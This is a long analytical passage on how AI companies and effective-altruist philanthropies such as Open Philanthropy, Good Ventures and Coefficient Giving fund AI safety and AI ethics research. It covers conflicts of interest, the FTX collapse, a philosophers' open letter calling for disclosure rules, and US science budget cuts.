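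Some readers of the post blamed the paper, complaining that it covered too much and asserted things it should have argued for. One commenter agreed that a field is unhealthy if people lose funding for criticising its leading ideas, but thought it proper for them to lose funding for criticising those ideas badly. The commenter added that funders have a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong arguments that could do harm. Others found that alarming because it would leave donors to decide which ideas are wrong.

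The commenter admitted that it is hard for people who hold the leading ideas to judge whether a criticism of those ideas is bad or merely unwelcome. Another commenter pointed out that an animal-rights funder may prefer applicants who care about animals, and a Christian funder those who accept the Bible. Few people would object to either, because a scholar who disagrees can apply elsewhere. The same preference does more damage in a field where most of the money comes from one source.

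A single dominant donor can also narrow a field without objecting to anybody's views. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In Telleen-Lawton's *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), Habryka says that projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, so a safe project could be rejected if its safety was not obvious. Habryka works in the same field and is not a disinterested witness. If he is right, though, an academic with an odd but harmless idea would be less likely to get funding than one with a conventional idea, whatever either thought of effective altruism.

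Coefficient Giving has asked other funders to join it, which directly addresses this objection. But the people most likely to join on a large scale own shares in Anthropic.

### Ties between the donors and the companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others, and Karnofsky married Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). He has since joined Anthropic and,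 Transformer reports, led the latest revision of its safety policy.

Most of the other ties in this table come from Politico's investigation in 2023, and some have probably ended since.

| Person | Role in philanthropy or research | Tie to a company |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor to Open Philanthropy | Joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021; OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company in 2016 |
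| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked | Led the 2021 investment in Anthropic |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy | One of Anthropic's four directors in 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Headed RAND, which received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | Joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors |

Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and did not buy shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the organisation or its grantees. RAND called Matheny a financially disinterested trustee. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

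His promise addresses the suspicion that he wants to get richer, but it leaves a conflict of interest in place and arguably spreads it. If Anthropic's profits pay for future grants, everyone who hopes for a grant has a small reason to want Anthropic to do well.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave Politico an example of how the ties could matter. She feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push Congress to license AI companies, and that only a few large companies could cope with licensing. The spokesman replied that strict rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies most and help smaller rivals. Politico found many experts who disagreed with him. But the companies disagreed about licensing too. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "looks like picking winners", so a donor with ties to both companies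 could not have been doing what both wanted.

Since 2023 the main issue has moved from Moskovitz's stake to the wealth of Anthropic's own staff. Transformer reported in March 2026 that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Dario Amodei, Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities, though nobody can enforce that promise. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy, which funds the consciousness project in Toronto, advises similar donors. A philosopher who would never sign a contract with Anthropic could therefore be paid with its shareholders' money, perhaps without knowing it.

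In 2026 a critic inside effective altruism set out, step by step, how donations from Anthropic's staff might weaken outside checks on the company. First, effective altruists ranked AI safety among the most important causes, which drew some of them into AI companies. Few people would dispute this. Some of the companies, above all Anthropic, then became enormously valuable and made their staff rich, as the stock market listing has since confirmed. Next, the staff give their money through advisers and funds that effective altruists built. This has hardly begun, because many employees cannot yet sell their shares, but their pledges make it likely. In the last step, some of the money reaches the organisations that evaluate and criticise the companies. Karnofsky has acknowledged this possibility. Transformer quotes him as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations"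 for non-profits that might review its safety claims.

The critic considered the step from such funding to capture the weakest part of the argument, since people often fund what they believe in and this isn't usually called capture. The critic's answer was that capture begins when a recipient can no longer publish findings that threaten the funder, even if it has no such findings now. A research institute that depends on a drug company's money has a problem even when the drug works.

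Even if they asked for nothing in return, Anthropic employees would tend to support research that improves the company's models or fits its safety policy, and would give less to groups that want it to slow down or stop. This would happen even if they disagreed on some things, as long as they shared enough information, friends and financial interests. Another effective altruist added that the agreement starts before employees join, because Anthropic mostly attracts people who already believe in what it is doing. Outside checks on the donors' judgement are also weak, because nobody can count the catastrophes a safety grant prevented the way a malaria charity counts the nets it hands out. Donors therefore rely on experts who often work for the companies or for organisations with the same donors.

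Unusually for an argument of this kind, it came with predictions for the next five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety non-profits.
- Organisations that have called for binding limits on AI development will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
- METR, the tester of dangerous abilities that refuses company money, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other funders outside the industry support it.

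The critic promised to concede if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the money and the research led to binding limits on Anthropic. Growing government spending in Britain, America and the European Union might bring that about, as might foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton. The critic also did not know what conflict-of-interest rules Coefficient Giving already had.

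The prediction about Anthropic's share of funding looks plausible given the size of the founders' pledge alone. If they gave 1% of it to AI safety, that would be about $1.1 billion at the listing price, more than five times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risks by the end of 2021. But if the prediction came true, it would show that the money was concentrated, not that anybody had become less willing to publish bad news. The comparison of growth rates comes closer to testing that, although groups that want to halt AI may struggle to raise money for other reasons. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. As with Cremer's account, outsiders cannot check the reason.

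Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, nonetheless told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's employees spending their money on improving their own industry, since it is the subject they know best. He also warned that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but a gift from an employee is not a financial interest in the ordinary sense of owning shares. Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, rejects the arrangement altogether. She told Gamboa that the public should define what the companies owe and that governments should do their own research on AI.

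DeVaan's remarks were about Anthropic's own giving, which is also growing. The company has committed $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, beginning with studies of the problem. Economists who take part will be using an AI company's money to study the harm AI causes.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt, exposing a fraud, and the FTX Future Fund dissolved. Transformer reports that this hurt non-profits that had counted on promised grants, and that grants already paid were clawed back. A university team in that position could lose a postdoc's salary for the coming year and be asked to return money it had already spent.

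Contracts that protect a grantee's freedom do not resolve objections to the source of the money. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded $200,000 to Future Perfect, a section of Vox, for a 2023 reporting project. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Vox, 2022) explains that Vox owned everything it produced and kept full editorial control. Vox still paused the project because of where the money had come from. An academic with a guaranteed right to publish would have faced the same choice.

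It is hard to blame the recipients, since a philosopher cannot audit a cryptocurrency exchange and any rich donor might turn out to be a criminal. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats and follows effective-altruist giving closely, told Transformer that Anthropic's wealth is different. He said its employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would reclaim their gifts even if the whole industry collapsed. That answers the worry about repayment, but not the concerns of grantees whose next instalment depends on a share price or who would feel complicit if an Anthropic model did serious harm.

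Vox argued that effective altruism was still worth keeping because it had saved many lives, but that it needed much stronger safeguards against another Bankman-Fried. For academics, the more lasting damage may have been having fewer funders to apply to. Shortly before the collapse, the Future Fund was running an essay contest that offered prizes for changing its mind. The fund estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and humanity would die out or lose most of its potential. Anyone whose analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35% could win $500,000. Because sceptics and pessimists could win the same amount, the contest was one of the better answers to the complaint that effective-altruist donors do not want to hear criticism.

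When FTX failed, entrants to the contest it had backed had already done the work. Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own contest in early 2023, with different judges and a smaller prize pool, so that their effort would not be wasted. This was considerate, but it also left researchers in the field more dependent on a single funder.

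## The case for taking the money and disclosing it

An academic who needs the money can accept it and tell readers who paid. Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, are philosophers of science who study how industries distort research. In an open letter published in July 2026, they asked every philosophy journal to require authors to disclose ties to industry and other conflicts of interest, but they did not ask anyone to turn down a grant.

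Ties to companies can help scholars. In *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, the Chinese journalist 许 (2026) points out that a company may have data nobody else holds, and that a philosopher who advises it may see an idea change a product. 许 also notes that research money is getting tighter and academic jobs remain scarce. A rule that lets people keep the money will therefore appeal to many academics who could not afford to refuse it.

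### What authors would have to report

Under the proposal extracted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, authors would report any potential conflict that "would reasonably appear to relate to their research". Some of the listed ties are financial, such as a job, a consultancy, a research grant or shares in a relevant company. Others may involve no payment, such as past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. A philosopher with early access to an unreleased Claude model would have to mention it even if Anthropic had never paid her. Philanthropic grants count too, so a member of the new group at the LSE would name Good Ventures when writing about AI.

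Most philosophers have never filled in a disclosure form. According to 许, O'Connor and Callender therefore suggest that journals give authors a standard checklist and print the answers with the paper. They also want journals to add disclosures to papers they have already published, and to have a policy for authors who fail to disclose a tie, with corrections or retractions where necessary.

More than 200 people had signed the letter by 12 July, including Naomi Oreskes, the Harvard historian who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, a book on the scientists who helped the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Patrick Lin, who works on the ethics of technology and says the letter concerns people like him, also signed. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter urged his blog's readers to sign.

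The editors of *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most selective journals, promised to consider the letter before they reopened to submissions. The journal had closed in January to clear a backlog and said it expected to reopen on 17 August. Before the letter, its instructions to authors contained no disclosure rule. Daily Nous, the news site where O'Connor and Callender set out their case, has since reported on new journals and new policies on AI-written papers, but none of its headlines mentions a journal adopting the proposal. This is only weak evidence that none has, since a journal could change its rules without an announcement.

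O'Connor and Callender call philosophy's disclosure norms "basically non-existent", which is a little unfair to several journals. Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics* requires authors at *Philosophy of Science* to report every research grant from the past 36 months whose source restricted how they could spend it, even if it did not pay for the paper, as well as other relevant ties. An ordinary acknowledgement names only the paper's funders. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, could write about AI in his own time and have no funder to acknowledge, but a rule like this would still require him to mention the contract.

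Philosophy journals usually hide authors' names from referees, and a disclosure could give a name away. *Philosophy of Science* and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* show disclosures to editors but not to referees. Under its *Publication Ethics and Policies*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* requires authors to withhold their funding sources until it has accepted the paper. This protects anonymity, but the referees, who are best placed to notice that an author has dodged an objection, judge the paper without knowing who funded it.

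### Choices that readers cannot see

Philosophers may not need to disclose their funding at all. Readers of a drug trial have to trust that the researchers did not drop patients with inconvenient results. A philosopher's argument is all on the page, and who paid for it does not affect whether it is sound.

Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, rejects this objection in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. A philosopher decides which question to ask, how much room to give each objection and how strongly to word the conclusion. She can spend three pages on a weak objection and two sentences on a strong one. Specialists may notice, but other readers can't know what an author with less at stake would have written.

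In one of Kumar's examples, a company funds a paper arguing that handing mental work to a machine *need not* erode a person's intellectual virtues. That could be true, and the paper could be faultless, even if it usually does erode them. The paper would be misleading only because the company chose to fund that question instead of the more important one of what usually happens. O'Connor and Callender give similar examples from other industries, such as research on misinformation that focuses much more on the behaviour of social media users than on the platforms.

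Compulsory disclosure would let researchers measure a pattern like this across a whole literature, which a disclosure on one paper cannot reveal. Published declarations would have filled many of the gaps in Abdalla and Abdalla's count of computer scientists.

O'Connor and Callender think philosophers never developed such habits because they used to receive little private money and like to think that outside forces do not affect them. Other philosophers had complained before. *Private Money in Political Philosophy*, published in Daily Nous, argued that the discipline cannot use a lack of public influence as an excuse when donors evidently think it has enough to be worth paying for. The piece also disclosed its author's seat on the advisory board of a Liberty Fund project on Adam Smith.

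UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as saying that there had been "much, much more connection" between industry and philosophy in the past five years. The Week reports that Sam Altman has claimed OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. If that is even roughly right, many authors would have ties to disclose.

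### Where reporting should stop

Lin signed the letter and then asked how much it would make people report. He worried about the paperwork, since the US National Science Foundation now asks for a separate entry for each collaborator and affiliation. He also asked whether he would have to declare an affiliation with a company that had only paid his fare to a conference on AI. He thought not, and he doubted that he could find out who had sponsored all his trips over the past 20 years.

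O'Connor answered that typical policies clearly cover travel gifts and that professors in California already have to report them. Lin, another philosopher who teaches in California, replied that the duty applies only to staff who make decisions for the university and to trips that are part of a research grant. Their disagreement is good evidence for Lin's complaint that the rules are confusing.

Callender recalled that drug companies used to send doctors on trips to the Bahamas and Paris until professional societies, journals and universities made rules about it. He did not want to draw a fixed line, but he thought a lavish AI ethics conference in Hawaii, open only to people who had never called for regulation, would look like a perk, while most academic travel would not. Another reader of the exchange suggested that authors report a trip if the organisers paid all the expenses and the paper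 overlaps with the event. A third suggested that each author keep a public register of interests, so that a trip that seemed irrelevant at the time would already be on record if the author later wrote about the sponsor's business.

In Philosophy and the Mind Sciences' *Publication Ethics*, the general test for disclosure is whether a tie would embarrass the author if it came out after publication. The test works well for a case that troubled Lin, in which someone who had mostly criticised Elon Musk attended a conference he sponsored. It would be awkward for that to emerge later, so the author should mention it. But the test requires less disclosure from authors who are less easily embarrassed.

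Lin also asked why scholars shouldn't disclose their religious and political commitments, or their voting records, since these lead to motivated reasoning too. *Science*, one of the letter's models, asks for personal beliefs that bear on a paper. In 2018 a graduate student joked about having to declare his children in a paper against anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have any, and Daily Nous' *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest* took the joke seriously and tried to define what counts as a conflict. O'Connor answered Lin that industry often enters academia to protect a dangerous product, and Lin replied that the same is true of some churches and political parties. A better reason for treating money differently is that readers can usually see a philosopher's beliefs in her argument, but not who paid her.

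Kumar has a different objection to the breadth of disclosure. He thinks making authors report close relationships with a company's staff goes too far. But Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president is such a relationship, and anyone reading a paper by him on Anthropic's safety policy would want to know about it. One reader of the exchange suggested a sensible compromise, in which the journal keeps this information and releases it on request.

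Kumar also dislikes asking for disclosures on old papers, because their authors submitted them under different norms. This complaint is weaker, since adding a note to a paper doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. He is more convincing when he says that a failure to disclose may deserve a correction rather than a retraction. Cambridge's policy usually reserves retraction for articles that readers should not rely on, or that contain plagiarism or report unethical research, and failing to disclose a grant does not affect whether a paper's argument is valid.

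The most serious gap, raised in a comment that nobody answered, is that some researchers sign non-disclosure agreements with the companies they work for. A journal could ask such an author to name the company and say that an agreement exists, without revealing what it covers. If the agreement forbids even that, the journal would have to either make an exception or reject the paper.

These disputes are all about what a disclosure rule should contain. Lin advised starting with ties that the law or existing norms already require people to report, and extending the list later if that seems worthwhile.

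### Whether AI ethics already leans against AI

Kumar accepts that philosophers with industry money have a conflict of interest, but he thinks it hardly matters next to the pressures on everybody else. "The vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative," he writes, listing algorithmic bias, surveillance, the loss of skills, environmental damage and unemployment among its common subjects. Following the philosopher Peter Königs, he blames professional incentives. Journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that commends it, and grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem. Academics also have personal reasons to resent AI, because students' AI-written essays have forced them to redesign their courses and cheap machine intelligence may lower their status. Kumar borrows a comparison from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who likens asking academics about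 AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. On this view, a few enthusiasts with industry money only make the field slightly less one-sided.

In a comment on Open Questions, a journal editor reported receiving nearly a dozen submissions that read as if a chatbot had written them. The most common kind argued that relying on AI is bad for knowledge. So few papers from one editor are very weak evidence, but they fit Kumar's description of a typical paper on AI.

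Kumar lists subjects but doesn't count papers. Ethicists in any field write mainly about problems, and nobody thinks that writing about patients who never consented means medical ethicists oppose medicine. Kumar concedes that whether there is too much criticism depends on how harmful AI is.

He also assumes that criticism of AI is unwelcome to the companies, which is not always true. He lists "value misalignment", the worry that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend, as a negative subject. But he suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk from AI because it makes their technology look world-changing. A paper can therefore be negative about AI and still suit the industry. Even an accurate count of negative papers would not show how much the industry's money had shaped the field.

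Callender granted Kumar's claim about the literature for the sake of argument, but replied that a small minority of industry-funded work can sway legislators and the press. He noted that most of the funding for the research that tied smoking to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, and the tobacco industry's strategy still worked. On climate change, he credited the physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others with a massive effect. This is a good reason to want disclosure, since a legislator reading a single paper is helped more by knowing who paid for it than by knowing the general opinion in the field. These precedents concern scientific facts, though, and it is less clear that a philosopher's article could delay a law in the same way.

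Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more, and in the opposite direction. Even if he is right, disclosure could do little about those incentives. Nearly every academic needs publications, so declaring this would tell readers nothing about any particular author. *Why I declare a conflict of interest and you should not* similarly argues that researchers in general need not treat the incentive to publish as a conflict or declare it. It recommends other remedies, such as teaching students about bias and having peers audit one another's work.

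Kumar compares such funding with that of the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants and which he says has a virtual monopoly on funding for the humanities. He cites a report in *The Atlantic* in which academics described twisting their research to fit Mellon's priorities. A commenter objected that Mellon pays for a topic and leaves the conclusions open, and that if this damaged a scholar's credibility, so would almost any grant. One reply was that nobody could win a social justice grant by arguing that capitalism increases wellbeing and freedom.

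Kumar's main complaint is that disclosure only works on readers who distrust the funder. Telling progressive colleagues about a progressive grant, he writes, is like telling the choir that the church paid. His argument appears to support more disclosure, and the letter would cover Mellon's grants too. But if he is right, a note about Anthropic would lower readers' trust and a note about Mellon would not, even where the two funders had the same influence. This challenges disclosure itself more directly than any other reply to the letter does. Whether he is right depends on how readers respond to such notes, which researchers have tested in experiments.

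### What might come after disclosure

Greco does not object to disclosure and said he would be happy for readers to know about his contract. But he was uneasy that O'Connor and Callender call disclosure a first step, "though likely not the last we'll need". Their account of the tobacco industry includes universities that stopped taking its money and journals that stopped reviewing papers it had paid for. A public registry of gifts would not bother Greco, but a norm against reviewing industry-connected work would be "something else entirely".

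Callender told him that they were advocating only transparency, and that cutting ties was for special cases. Callender also described measures in between. The University of California can accept tobacco money, but an offer triggers a special review. Universities could reform the committees that vet gifts, or set up a panel like the ones that approve experiments on people. All these measures would have an institution judge the money before it arrives, instead of leaving readers to judge it after it is disclosed.

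Kumar finds the letter's closing paragraph unsettling because it invites departments and professional bodies to consider "protective policies" and suggests that journals may wish to go beyond disclosure. In his essay, he also develops the question he put to Callender about cutting ties, arguing that disclosure is far too weak if AI companies do as much harm as Philip Morris. He expects some signatories to draw the stricter conclusion, and he recalls the open letter demanding that the journal *Hypatia* retract Rebecca Tuvel's article on transracialism.

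Some of the letter's admirers do want more. The philosopher Mich Ciurria, who called it "wonderful", wrote the paper presented in Biopolitical Philosophy's *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* (2025). That post calls on philosophers to reject all donations from billionaires, arguing that billionaires use them to spread ideas that harm disabled people.

Disclosure rules do not always lead to bans. Medical journals still publish trials that drug companies pay for, with the funding stated, and refuse tobacco money more often because tobacco has no comparable benefit. AI companies look more like drug companies, whose products do both good and harm, so O'Connor and Callender can consistently ask for disclosure without a ban. Legal scholars provide a closer precedent. ASCOLA, the largest international society for competition law, has had a disclosure policy since 2018, and Shi, an editor at the website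 ProMarket, interviewed members of the committee that recently updated it. Fears of industry capture had been growing in that field too, but the committee still produced a disclosure policy rather than a ban.

Kumar also fears that colleagues will identify "offenders" and shun them once philosophers have named their funders, which could happen without any new rule. Journals can withhold a disclosure from referees until they have accepted the paper, but not from a hiring committee that reads the published version and dislikes Anthropic or effective altruism. A postdoc looking for her next job has much more to lose from that than a tenured professor.

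## The case made by funders and by researchers who accept

Academics who take money from AI companies or effective-altruist philanthropies can defend doing so, without denying that money influences people, by arguing that the research would not happen otherwise and that every other funder has an agenda too. Funders add that they pay their critics too, and companies add that nobody can study the most advanced models properly without their help.

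### Research that would otherwise go undone

OpenAI made a simple version of this argument when it gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched this fund in 2025 for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its money did not affect which projects were chosen and only let the institute fund more of those that had already passed review.

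According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 people or teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, so OpenAI's contribution should pay for at least five projects that would otherwise have had to wait or find another funder. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what such systems should remember or deliberately forget. Both hold named chairs and would presumably have gone on doing economics without the grant, so it probably matters more to any younger researchers they hire with it.

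In the United States, academics can no longer count on public money. In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed a 2027 budget of $4 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a cut of about 55% from roughly $8.75 billion, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Congress had largely rejected a similar cut the year before. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that House appropriators have backed a 20% cut this time, while their Senate counterparts proposed a modest rise in November. The government is running at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. The law firm Akin suggests in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) that the decision may pass to the new Congress, which Democrats will control from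 January. A cut as large as the administration proposed therefore looks unlikely.

Economists and psychologists may lose much more than the overall budget suggests. In April the NSF also announced that it would close its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences. The directorate gives out about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in these fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. Scholars and societies, including FABBS, sued in November. In their complaint, they list studies of the use and effects of AI among the research that would be lost. They also say that Congress had told the NSF not to cut the directorate's budget by more than 5%, as Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* reports. If so, a generous budget from Congress will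 not guarantee funding for psychologists.

These losses add to the 1,752 NSF grants, worth $1.4 billion, that the government cancelled in 2025, according to Cummings (2026) in *$242 Billion for AI Startups. Budget Cuts for AI Researchers*. The total includes 320 social science grants worth $91 million. Cummings writes for a company that sells grant-writing software, so the figures need checking. The article also cites a finding by AUTM, an association for university technology transfer, that industry supplied only 6.8% of research spending in 2023. Companies could not replace the federal government across all of science, but they could easily pay for a field as small as AI safety.

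Researchers are already looking for private money. In *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*, Deng (2026) cites figures from 55 American research universities showing that they admitted 15% fewer PhD students this autumn than last. Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, still applies to the NSF but is increasingly approaching family foundations and companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer in San Diego, got through delays in his federal grants by spending royalties and discretionary funds from companies. None of the donors Deng names is a frontier AI company, so researchers who need private money may be able to get it from firms they do not study.

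Government programmes on AI safety fill only a small part of the gap, and they are not always free of company money. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, and its advisory board at launch included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In the United States, the TRAILS consortium's seed grants are meant to help teams compete for larger grants elsewhere, as Ventsias reports, but the NSF may have fewer of those to give.

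The American government spends heavily on using AI. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to physics and other sciences, will spend $434 million on 297 grants in its first year, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. That is more than the threatened NSF directorate gives all the social sciences in a year, but little of it is likely to fund research on how AI affects people.

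The argument from necessity therefore works well for many economists and psychologists who study AI, and for junior researchers on short contracts in any field. It is weaker for a tenured philosopher, who could write the same article on her university salary. Even where it works, it shows only that the grant does good. The lack of other funding that justifies taking the grant also gives a researcher a stronger reason not to offend the funder. The colleagues who warned Cremer and Kemp were afraid of causing such offence.

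### Priorities that funders admit

If every funder has priorities, one that publishes them is easier to judge. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for example, Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It explains why it thinks the subject matters, which projects it wants and what it won't fund. A political scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated can see these priorities before applying, and anyone who reads the research later can see them too.

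Public funders also have agendas, which they do not always announce. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes May 2025 messages in which an official attached to the Trump administration's cost-cutting team wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to end. The president's science adviser later told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals the NSF funds. A spokesperson has since said that the adviser was speaking only for his own office.

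Researchers have also sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They allege that it screens grants for 235 keywords on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and misinformation, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process*. The NIH declined to comment. A scholar who studies misinformation produced by AI might reasonably feel freer with a grant from Coefficient Giving than with one from the American government.

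But people who depend on public money can fight back in ways that a private funder's applicants cannot. The campaign group Democracy Forward obtained the NSF messages through freedom of information requests, and researchers have taken both agencies to court. Congress has also blocked a proposed rule that would expand political review of grants, though only until 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). These remedies are slow and unreliable. For example, when a judge ordered the NIH to restore cancelled grants, the Supreme Court blocked that part of his order. But an applicant whom Good Ventures turns down cannot demand its emails and would have little hope of suing it for preferring other ideas.

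Philanthropies do not publish all their priorities either. Around the end of 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, wrote a public note to correct what he considered misconceptions about what his team funded. When a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures and wondered whether it was closed to right-of-centre policy work, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy" and did not list them. He added that his team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors and that millions of dollars were available, but that it lacked good proposals.

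The reader complained that people need to know what a funder as important as Good Ventures will refuse, because they choose careers based on it. The reader did not blame Good Ventures for avoiding causes its donors dislike. But a law professor with a conservative case for regulating AI could spend months on a proposal before learning that Good Ventures won't fund it. Defenders say stated priorities are easier to judge, but outsiders learned about this one only because somebody asked.

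In an older dispute, a grantee defended its funder. The manager of two effective-altruist funds had given over $1 million to five organisations and ruled out universities. A philosopher of science objected that favouring people inside the movement increased the danger of confirmation bias, and that the money should go to whoever had the best methods. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute replied, after disclosing that Open Philanthropy was the institute's largest donor and that the same manager had approved its grant. The manager's stated reason for excluding universities was that he wanted to make staff more productive, for example by paying for childcare. The head of operations thought this was his real reason, because Oxford could not pay for its employees' childcare directly or raise their salaries above its standard scale.

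This reply is partly reassuring because it shows that university pay rules limit what a donor can do for an individual academic. An AI company that hires a philosopher faces no such limit. But the reply did not settle whether the manager had judged universities fairly. The objector noted that some European grants pay for relief from teaching, which would also have given academics more time, and thought no one could assess the decision without knowing which projects the manager had considered. Another of the manager's defenders was working at Open Philanthropy that summer and said so. Both defenders may have been right, but someone with no connection to the funder would have been more persuasive.

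### Money for critics

Open Philanthropy's staff have tried to show that its money pays for criticism. Muehlhauser shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier AI companies. He called it a convenience sample. A reader pointed out that two of the critics were journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser withdrew them. The reader also questioned the inclusion of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, recalling that the centre had once avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest, but the centre had received a grant in 2022.

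Even a perfect list of this kind would prove less than it seems to, because a donor who fears AI has no reason to mind when a grantee attacks OpenAI, and may have made the grant for that purpose. Criticism of Anthropic is a better test, given Moskovitz's investment in it, and criticism of the donors themselves is better still. In the same exchange, a critic of Open Philanthropy accepted that it was happy to work with people highly critical of it, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less tolerant and that publicly attacking Moskovitz could reduce a grantee's chances of funding.

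The guess matters more if Good Ventures supplies nearly all the money. The critic said it supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said the share was lower, especially for his own team's grants, but did not give a figure.

Muehlhauser's opinions show that a grant-maker with ties to a company need not flatter it. He was on Anthropic's board in 2023, yet he has written that since 2010 he has thought everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions. He is less sure once he accounts for other people's views. He wants people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and often, because he thinks the main obstacle to reducing the danger is a lack of political will.

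He also thinks public argument is only a small part of what is needed, and that most concrete progress has come from people who worked behind the scenes for years on projects such as chip export controls, the European Union's code of practice and companies' own safety policies. A grant-maker who believes this will naturally spend more on discreet work with governments and companies than on campaigns against them. That would be an innocent explanation for Holly Elmore's difficulty raising money for PauseAI US.

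Company money has also reached people with very different ideas about how to build AI. One of the Alignment Project's first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's design has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the checker is trained to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its work as making increasingly autonomous systems safe through gradual release. However, LawZero's design differs from OpenAI's approach without accusing the company of anything, and the British institute chose the project.

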